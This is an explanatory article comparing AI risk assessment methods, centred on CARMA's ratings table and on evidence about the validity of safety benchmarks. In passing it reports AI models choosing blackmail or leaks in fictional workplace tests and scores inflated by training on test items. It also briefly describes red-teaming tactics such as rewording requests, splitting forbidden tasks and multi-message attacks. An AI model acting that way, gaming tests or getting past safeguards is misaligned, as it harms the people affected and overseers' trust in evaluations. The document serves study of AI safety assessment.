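# Comparing AI risk assessment methods: benchmarks, evaluations, safety cases, responsible scaling policies and audits

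## The methods and the table that compares them

AI risk assessment means judging how much harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is, usually to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or keep working on it. AI developers assess their own models, and government institutes, research groups and auditors assess them from outside. Some assessors test the model, others write arguments about its safety, and auditors may inspect the company that built it.

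A developer preparing to release a new model may have a score on a safety benchmark, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, a written argument that the model is safe (a safety case), a company policy on how to handle more capable models, and an auditor's report. The developer has to work out what it can conclude from each. A high benchmark score does not show whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and a clean audit may cover procedures that have little to do with what the model can do.

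In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a nonprofit project in the United States, compared the main methods of assessing AI risk. Their paper, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), includes a table that rates nine methods high, medium or low on nine criteria. Understanding the table requires knowing some terms, starting with "risk".

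### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a language model's ability to help someone break into a company's computer network. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to harm over some period, such as a year. Severity is how bad the harm would be. A break-in that takes a shop's website offline for an afternoon is less severe than one that leaves a hospital without patient records for a week.

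Risk combines likelihood and severity. In its simplest form it is a product:

risk = likelihood × severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 benchmarks, recommends this form. Suppose the attack on the shop has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a year and would cost $100,000, while the attack on the hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $100 million. The expected losses are $10,000 and $100,000 a year, so the hospital attack carries ten times the risk even though it is a hundred times less likely.

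Those figures are invented, and for most harms from advanced AI nobody has the records needed to calculate real ones. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

The likelihood of a cyberattack also depends on several steps. Someone has to want to attack and has to get access to the model. The developer's mitigations, such as filters or restricted access, have to let the request through. The model's help has to be good enough to matter, and the target's own defences have to fail. The damage then depends on what the attacker does once inside. Most assessment methods examine only one or two of these steps closely, which largely explains why their results can seem to disagree.

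The example is plausible. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, found growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. According to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist their operations.

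### What goes into each method and what comes out

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likens it to a class exam in which every model answers the same questions and is graded by criteria set in advance. For the cyberattack hazard, the items might be several hundred requests for help with hacking, and the score might be the share that the model refuses. Anyone with access to the model and the items can run the test. The result is a number, so it is easy to compare one model with another or with last year's version. That number usually leaves out severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to a pass/fail rate. On such a test, helping to deface a website and helping to shut down a power station could each count as one failure.

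Some benchmark makers publish all their questions, while others keep some back as a private holdout so that developers cannot train a model on them before the test. A model trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants.

Evaluations, or evals, are tests designed to draw out dangerous capabilities or behaviour from a particular AI system. They may include benchmarks, but they can also involve long practical tasks, specialist tools and human participants. CSET separates evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of what happens when people use the model. The first kind might test whether a model can find a flaw in software. The second includes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. An uplift study of hacking could show that novices finish sooner with the model,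 or that skilled attackers manage something they could not do before.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran an evaluation of this hazard in late 2026 using a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit its own way into a company network where the designers had planted no weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models named in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In terms of the steps above, AISI measured how good the models' work was and removed the mitigation step by switching off their cyber safeguards. The results are therefore strong evidence of the models' ability, but they don't show what a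 member of the public could get from the same models.

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get past a model's safeguards by rewording requests, splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or using automated tools to generate attacks in bulk. For the cyberattack, a red team might spend two weeks trying to get working attack code from the public version of a model, then give the developer a list of the methods that worked. CSET treats red teaming as one kind of evaluation and warns that people now use the term for several activities.

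A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it, drawing on evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and reasoning. It has a main claim at the top and supporting claims below. The main claim might be that offering a model to verified business customers will not make serious cyberattacks appreciably more likely. One way to support this is to show that the model lacks the necessary skill, which specialists call an inability argument. The developer could not use that argument for a model that has just broken into AISI's hardest network, so the case would have to rest on the safeguards or on who gets access.

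Responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which developers also call frontier safety frameworks or preparedness frameworks, are published company policies that link levels of AI capability to safeguards and decisions. The company decides in advance on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it promises to take further action, and then uses evaluation results to make decisions under the policy. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met its policy's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI takes this to mean that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the classification required stronger safeguards. These policies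 have become common, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated claims or standards. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) describes one form as the analysis of a specific harm using a defined benchmark, metric or requirement. The auditor may be a team inside the company, an outside firm or a public body, so audits vary in their independence. Auditors use documents, interviews and sometimes direct access to the model to reach a finding, for instance that the developer did or did not meet the standard. As a result, a company may have to fix a fault, or may lose access to a market until it does.

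Audits vary so much in depth that Wisakanto and colleagues rate three types separately. A typical narrow audit might check that a developer ran the cyber tests it had promised and kept the records. In a deep bespoke audit, specialists study one risk at length, and might test whether safeguards against hacking work in practice. The third type is the "scalable (AGI) safety audit", which, judging by its name, is meant to keep up as systems become more capable. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task.

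Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) traces paths from a hazard to harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. Engineers developed it for complex machinery, and it became prominent during the Apollo programme before spreading through the nuclear and chemical industries. CARMA has adapted it for AI in a workbook that developers, evaluators or regulators can fill in. For the cyberattack, the assessors would start with a feature of the model, such as its skill at writing software, and write out scenarios in which that skill leads to harm. They would then assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band and record their reasons. In *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, CARMA describes the product as a report card that shows the highest level of risk found for each group of features and is meant to be read alongside the scenarios.

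In practice these methods depend on one another. A company with a scaling policy needs evaluations to determine when a model has crossed a threshold. The same evaluation results may serve as evidence in a safety case, and an auditor may later check whether the company ran the evaluations properly. A PRA can use all of this as evidence for its estimates. Three of the developer's five documents may therefore rely on the same test results.

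### The CARMA table

Wisakanto and colleagues put the full ratings in an appendix to their paper. H stands for high, M for medium and L for low.

| Assessment method | Fine grain | Good proxy to safety | Societal threat surface coverage | Robust to mitigation failure | Threat surface guidance | Guidance by system property | Supports prospective analysis | Enforces objectivity | Considers harm severity |
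|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks (no holdout) | H | L | M | L | M | L | L | L | L |
| Safety benchmarks (private holdout) | H | L | M | L | M | L | L | H | L |
| Evals | H | M | L | M | L | L | L | M | M |
| Responsible scaling policies | L | M | L | L | M | L | M | L | M |
| Safety cases | M | H | M | L | M | M | H | L | H |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | M | H | H | H | H | H | H | L | H |
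| Typical narrow AI safety audits | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | M | M |
| Deep bespoke AI safety audits | H | H | L | M | L | L | L | M | M |
| Scalable (AGI) safety audits | H | H | M | M | M | M | L | M | M |

CARMA presents the comparison on the project page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, which rates methods as high, medium or low on each criterion. High means that the method performs strongly on the criterion or covers it comprehensively, medium means that it partly fulfils the criterion, and low means that it addresses it little or not at all. The ratings have no numbers or weights, so the table does not give a total score.

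PRA has seven high ratings, safety cases have three, and no other method has more than two. PRA is the only method rated high for coverage of the threat surface, robustness to mitigation failure, threat surface guidance and guidance by system property. Its one low rating is for objectivity. The two benchmark rows differ only in objectivity, which is rated low without a private holdout and high with one. CARMA concludes that no method excels on every criterion, that many current methods are weak on coverage and mitigation failure, and that PRA's performance is the most balanced.

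Scaling policies and safety cases do more than assess risk. A scaling policy, for example, also governs what a company does next. Wisakanto and colleagues say their analysis of both covers only the assessment methods that these documents use, prescribe or build on. A low rating for scaling policies is therefore not a judgment on whether companies should have them.

### What the nine criteria mean

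CARMA defines each criterion in a sentence or two. "Fine grain" refers to the level of detail. A fine-grained method lets an assessor study one component of a risk, such as a model's skill at finding flaws in web servers, while a coarse-grained method gives a view of the whole system. CARMA describes both neutrally, so a low rating in this column is not necessarily a fault.

A proxy is something people measure in place of the thing they want to know. Assessors have little choice but to use proxies, because they can't test for cyberattack risk by letting a model attack a real hospital. CSET says that evaluators of biological weapons risk can likewise measure only intermediate factors, such as whether a model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. "Good proxy to safety" refers to how closely a method's result tracks actual safety. For example, a score is a poor proxy if models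 that score better are no less useful to attackers.

Three of the criteria deal with the range of possible harms and how an assessor finds them. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "societal threat landscape" for the set of pathways by which AI systems pose direct or indirect risks to society and the biosphere. This is much the same as the "threat surface" in the table's column headings. Coverage is how much of that landscape a method considers, and CARMA suggests the number of threat models as one way to gauge it. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps and with what result. One example is a criminal gang using an AI model to write ransomware and lock a hospital's files. Another is an AI model breaking into a network on its own while pursuing some other task. An assessor who considers only the gang has less coverage than one who considers both.

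"Threat surface guidance" concerns whether the method gives assessors a systematic way to explore that landscape. This differs from coverage. A well-informed team might think of forty ways for a model to assist an attack without any help from its method, so the assessment would have wide coverage but no guidance. A less experienced team using the same method might think of only six. "Guidance by system property" concerns whether the capabilities and features of the particular system under assessment shape the questions that assessors ask. For example, a model that can run code and browse the web raises questions about cyberattacks that do not arise for a chatbot that can only return text.

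According to CARMA, a method is "robust to mitigation failure" if it includes the possibility that safeguards fail, estimates how likely that failure is, and accounts for it in the result. Adding a sentence to the report conceding that no safeguard is perfect is not enough. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. An assessor who assumes the filter always works will put the risk close to zero. To meet the criterion, the assessor has to estimate how often attackers get past it. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and people make 1,000 serious attempts in a year, about 20 will get through, and the final estimate has to reflect the damage those 20 could do.

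A method supports prospective analysis when assessors can use it to identify leading indicators of risk, which are early signs that danger is growing, instead of judging a system only after the developer has built or deployed it. For the cyberattack hazard, a leading indicator might be a steady rise in the size of the simulated networks that successive models can break into.

CARMA defines objectivity as needing little or no subjective input, and gives a benchmark as an example. This seems slightly at odds with the table, which gives benchmarks without a private holdout a low rating. The column heading, "enforces objectivity", may explain the difference. A scoring rule works mechanically whether or not the items are secret, but a developer that has seen the items can train its model on them and so influence the result despite the rule. This reading is plausible, though CARMA does not state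 it.

The last criterion is whether a method accounts for how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A method that counted only the chance of a successful attack would wrongly rank the shop as a more serious problem than the hospital.

### Who made the ratings

The ratings come from CARMA, whose stated mission is to lower the risks to humanity and the biosphere from transformative AI. CARMA says only that the ratings rest on "expert analysis" of each method's capabilities and limitations. It does not say on the project page or beside the table how many experts took part, whether they rated the methods separately before discussing them, or what evidence would move a rating from medium to high. In one version of the appendix, Wisakanto and colleagues describe the criteria and scores as preliminary findings that they expect to refine in a longer review of assessment methods.

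CARMA, which made the comparison, also designed the AI version of PRA, the method with the best ratings. It released the first version of its PRA workbook in November 2024 and the paper in April 2025. The comparison appears in the paper and on the project's web pages as part of the case for the new framework. The choice of criteria matters as much as the ratings, and CARMA chose the qualities it considered necessary for a comprehensive analysis of the threat landscape, which is the task it built its framework for. Speed and cost are not among the nine criteria, although CARMA lists the time and expertise that a thorough PRA requires as one of the framework's weaknesses. It also lists subjectivity in the probability estimates, which is consistent with the low rating it gave PRA for objectivity.

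The table has no row for red teaming, although Wisakanto and colleagues name it among the six main approaches now in use, alongside benchmarks, evaluations, scaling policies, safety cases and audits. They discuss its limits in the text and see it as sharing many of the weaknesses of evaluations, in particular that a failed attempt to draw out a capability does not prove that the capability is absent. But they treat the two as separate methods, so the "Evals" row should not be read as a rating of red teaming.

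## Safety benchmarks as a proxy for safety

Wisakanto and colleagues give safety benchmarks a low rating as a proxy for safety, with or without private test items. They argue that a higher score often reflects a more sophisticated system rather than a safer one, and that narrow test cases show only part of what a system does. They add that models reach human-level scores on new tests within months, after which the tests provide little information about the limits of dangerous abilities. Other researchers have measured several of these problems, and their results support the low rating for broad claims about a model's safety, but benchmarks are better evidence for narrow claims.

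### What makes a proxy good

A good proxy for safety rises and falls with safety. For example, a benchmark might score models by the share of 500 requests for hacking help that they refuse. If model A refuses 95% and model B refuses 80%, the score is a good proxy to the extent that attackers would get less help from A than from B. Measurement specialists call this construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its makers claim it measures. The construct here is usefulness to attackers, which nobody can observe directly.

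A benchmark is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, but a reliable score isn't necessarily valid. Model A could score 95% every time and still be just as useful to attackers if they can get past its refusals by rewording the request. If A's score swings between 75% and 97% with small changes in wording, it is unreliable, and a tester can't tell whether A is safer than B.

A benchmark resists gaming if developers cannot raise the score without making the model safer. A model trained on the 500 published requests might refuse all of them and still answer a harmful request outside the set. The benchmark may then have been valid when it was released but stopped being valid once developers optimized for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The CARMA table covers validity in its proxy column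 and apparently covers gaming in its objectivity column, but it has no column for reliability.

Validity also depends on what people use the score for, a point that *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) takes from educational testing theory. The hacking score might be good evidence that a model refuses plain requests for hacking help but poor evidence that it is safe to release.

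### How a benchmark turns a harm into a number

A benchmark maker chooses which harms to test, writes prompts, collects the model's answers, has a judge label them and combines the labels into a score. Each of these steps can leave out something relevant to safety.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. The first version covered text chatbots in US English. Risks outside that scope cannot affect the grade, so a model could earn the top grade and still be dangerous as an agent that runs its own code.

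The prompts then narrow each category to particular requests. AILuminate uses one prompt and one reply per test, which makes each answer easier to assess. Ghosh and colleagues accept that this misses hazards that emerge over a longer conversation. For example, the benchmark doesn't test for an attacker who spreads a request over ten innocent-looking messages.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the model is tested. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and organise its work. The main study scored 60,112 answers. A smaller experiment gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the models' safety scores were 19.6 percentage points higher on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want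 to hear) and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these differences reflect the combined change in format and scoring, and don't show that removing the options made the models safer.

One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, apparently because splitting the task often dropped the answer options. But on the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company building a product on either model could not have used the bare model's score to predict the change.

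Next, a judge has to decide whether each answer is unsafe. Benchmarks often have thousands of answers, so their makers tend to use another language model for this. AILuminate uses several specialised models together, and people check a small share of the labels. A cheaper approach is to search the answers for phrases typical of a refusal. Gringras found that a keyword search like this would have changed the conclusion in four of five cases, reversing it in some.

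Even with perfect labels, the final calculation can mislead. In a benchmark called R-Judge, the model under test reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

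Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the 571 records. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed a larger share of the unsafe ones. The program's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

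AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe, just like one that refuses. A model can therefore appear safe only because it lacks the skill to finish the task.

### What a review of 210 benchmarks found

These examples come from a few benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives some idea of how common such problems are. It reviews papers that introduced a safety-related benchmark, found by searching the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences and a preprint library. Its definition of safety includes fairness, privacy and robustness. The reviewers coded the papers in batches and checked one another's work. New batches stopped revealing new kinds of problem after 160 benchmarks, and the reviewers continued to 210 to make sure.

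They sorted the benchmarks by how well researchers know and understand the risk, using a scheme adapted from Wisakanto and colleagues. There were 170 benchmarks for "known knowns", meaning documented harms with established tests, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 covered "known unknowns", risks that researchers expect but don't yet understand well, for instance by searching automatically for new jailbreaks. Only five covered "unknown knowns", risks that specialists elsewhere have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. The last two tested for "unknown unknowns", or behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

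The final count is partly a matter of definition, since a risk stops being unknown once somebody writes a test for it. The uneven counts for the other risks are harder to excuse. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on generative AI, found a similar imbalance, with many benchmarks for bias and toxicity but few for privacy, deepfakes and the failures of AI agents.

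Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) scored models mainly or entirely by pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their makers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

The review also found problems with validity. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model gave isolated answers rather than holding a conversation. Only 79 tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Without such a link, nobody can say what a change in the score means. For example, if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm. The reviewers describe benchmark scores as proxies of proxies, because a set of prompts stands in for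 the harm and a number stands in for the answers.

The percentages are rough, and the reviewers treat the counts as indicative. They coded until no new patterns appeared, which is a good way to find different kinds of problems but does not produce a random sample. Still, 79% is far enough above half that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

### From refusal rates to exposure

One reason a pass/fail rate is a weak proxy for risk is that it leaves out how often people make each kind of request. The reviewers suggest a simple correction:

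estimated frequency of unsafe answers = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The reviewers took refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. The table shows their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unsafe answers per million queries |
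|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold because users ask for sexual content far more often. (A shorter table elsewhere in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results of these two categories. Its inputs multiply out to about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, which do not match the results beside them. The figures above come from the appendix, where the sums work.)

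The correction multiplies every model's failure rate within a category by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the models there, but it can reverse their order across categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its optional safety filters off, refused 82.8% of all AIR 2024 prompts, and the small version of Llama 3 refused 70.9%. Adding up the four categories above gives about 19,700 unsafe answers per million queries for Gemini and 13,700 for Llama. Llama's estimate is lower despite its lower overall refusal rate because it refuses more of the sexual requests, which are the common ones.

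These numbers are not forecasts. WildChat's users may not resemble those of a given product, and the formula assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse benchmark prompts, which may be more blatant or more carefully worded. The formula also ignores severity, so 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. The reviewers account for severity in separate estimates of legal liability and of harm to teenagers seeking mental-health advice.

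### The same answers under different judges

The exposure formula takes the refusal or failure rate as given, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* how much such a rate can depend on the judge. They used five popular benchmarks that should agree more than most, because their harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies.

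Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions and thresholds. They ran all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models. Six were versions that developers had trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine, and three were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers on a given set of prompts came from the scoring.

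The differences were large. The table shows what share of the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions, each scorer labelled unsafe.

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Share labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy | 29% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
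| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |

Depending on the scorer, a company could report that the same set of model answers was unsafe 12% or 97% of the time. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is an extreme case because it labels nearly every answer unsafe, whatever the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore left it out of their model rankings.

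Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer but kept the prompts fixed, and when they changed the prompts but kept the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. With so few models, the result is only suggestive, and they present it that way.

The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Gemma 2, the safest model overall, stayed among the three safest in every combination, and two of the three abliterated models (models with their refusals removed) stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination. This is a problem for buyers, who are more likely to be choosing between two mid-ranked models than between a safe one and an abliterated one.

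Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how closely different benchmarks' rankings of the models matched with how closely a single benchmark's rankings matched across different categories. They measured both with Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order). If a category is a real and distinct construct, the correlation between benchmarks should be higher than the correlation across categories. Fraud met this test, at 0.84 against 0.81, as did adult content, physical harm and economic harm, all by small margins. Privacy fell far short, at 0.29 against 0.69, and political campaigning and hate did little better. In those three categories, a model's rank depended more on which benchmark was used than on which harm the benchmark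 was meant to measure.

Results diverge further when benchmarks target different behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent. InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but the second-worst on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Each benchmark may measure its own target properly, but a developer choosing a model by one of these scores would have chosen differently by another.

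Averaging several benchmarks does not clearly solve the problem. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would tell models apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is so wide that the combined score could be nearly useless or very good.

### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks can also agree with one another simply because they all reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

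They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ is that set of weights, then

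capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capability score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. Some of the results are below.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
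| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

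The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability at least as strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. They recommended that makers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

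A high correlation means that a higher score is poor evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything, since the score would probably have risen without it. The benchmark may still be valid. A model that knows more may really mislead people less, which is a benefit even if it came from making the model larger. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

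The negative correlations are just as important for risk assessment. On biological weapons knowledge, the most capable models were the least safe, and this correlation was as strong as any of the positive ones. An average of ETHICS and WMDP scores could stay level while models got better at answering ethics questions and learned more dangerous biology.

The models in that study are now old. Wang and colleagues later tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the link with capability depends on how the score is calculated. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they had data on just nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations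 from small groups of models.

They also compared capability with two kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks they were auditing. More capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional workplace scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Within individual companies' model families, some correlations were positive and others negative, and they averaged close to zero, while models of similar capability from different companies differed noticeably in safety. The *Safetywashing* result therefore does not mean that all safety scores are capability scores. Each benchmark needs to be checked, preferably again with each new generation of models.

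### What private test items fix

Developers can unintentionally train a model on published test questions, because the huge amounts of internet text they use include published benchmarks. Keeping the questions private prevents this. AILuminate has hidden official prompts and a separate practice set, so developers can prepare for the test but can't memorise it. This supports CARMA's high objectivity rating for benchmarks with a private holdout.

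The other weaknesses remain, so the low rating as a proxy also makes sense. Labelling every record unsafe still scores about 0.69 on R-Judge. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would still label nearly every answer unsafe if the questions were secret. Private prompts can still cover the wrong harms or stop after one message. A developer can also train on the practice set until its model handles that style of prompt well, and some of the improvement may not carry over to the way real users write.

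Keeping a benchmark's prompts secret has drawbacks too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell explained much of the disagreement between scorers by reading the prompts that caused it, many of which fell between discussing a harm and assisting with it. Outsiders can't do that with hidden prompts and have to trust the benchmark's maker to find the faults. Hidden prompts can also leak. Testing a model that runs only on a company's servers requires sending the prompts to those servers, and they stay private only if the company does not keep them for training.

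### The case for benchmarks

Much of the evidence against benchmarks comes from running them, which shows some of their strengths. Gringras is the sole author of a study with more than 60,000 scored answers, while an uplift study that size would be far beyond most research groups. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, so other researchers can rerun them, change one part at a time and find out what went wrong. Few other methods of assessing AI risk allow this.

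A shared test also lets people compare models from different companies. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument for AILuminate. For buyers and policymakers, it gives each model one of five grades from Poor to Excellent, and for specialists it breaks the results down by hazard. They also say that no such test can guarantee safety.

Benchmarks find real faults. In Gringras's study, models simply went along with the user in about two-thirds of their direct answers on the sycophancy test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings consistently put two models with their refusals removed near the bottom, so the benchmarks can detect a large loss of safety training even though they disagree about middling models. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions in the fictional scenarios, compared with 1% for o3-mini, and a second judge gave nearly identical scores.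 They also found that models with good AgentHarm scores tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but provides little evidence about safety in general.

A bad result on a safety benchmark is usually more informative than a good one. If a model gives working instructions for a crime, an assessor can read the answer and confirm the fault. But even a thousand refusals don't rule out a harmful answer to the next prompt. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same limit.

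CARMA's low rating is therefore fair when a company presents a single benchmark score as a measure of a model's safety. It is too harsh when a developer runs the same benchmark before and after changing a model, with the same prompts, judge and settings. Many of the distortions affect both runs alike, so a sharp drop in the score is good reason to investigate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that anyone publishing a score also publish the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. Readers can then distinguish a claim like "this model gave specific harmful details in 12% of answers" from the much broader claim that it is 88% safe.

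## What evaluations can and cannot prove

Wisakanto and colleagues rate evaluations as a medium proxy for safety, one step above benchmarks. An evaluation usually tests something closer to the harm in question, because the testers give the model a long practical task and try hard to get it to perform well. But as with benchmarks, a result that shows danger is much stronger evidence than one that shows none.

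### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start with a threat model and then need a task that resembles the threat and is safe to run. For a test called The Last Ones, AISI's threat was an attacker who takes over a small, weakly defended company network. AISI simulated such a network, in which a full takeover takes 32 steps, so it could record how far a model got as well as whether it finished.

The next stage is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators revise the instructions, supply tools, give the model more time and let it try again. They may train it further on similar tasks. They often use a version without safeguards, since a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure.

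A raw score means little without a comparison, such as a human baseline, which is how well or how quickly people do the same task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step task, would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

When the threat is a person using a model for help, an uplift study is more direct than testing the model alone. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and give both groups the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. In an invented example, 20 of 100 people succeed with the model and 12 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. Even with 200 volunteers, these results are consistent with the model making no difference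 or more than doubling the success rate. Evaluators often test the model alone, partly because recruiting enough people with the right level of skill is slow and expensive.

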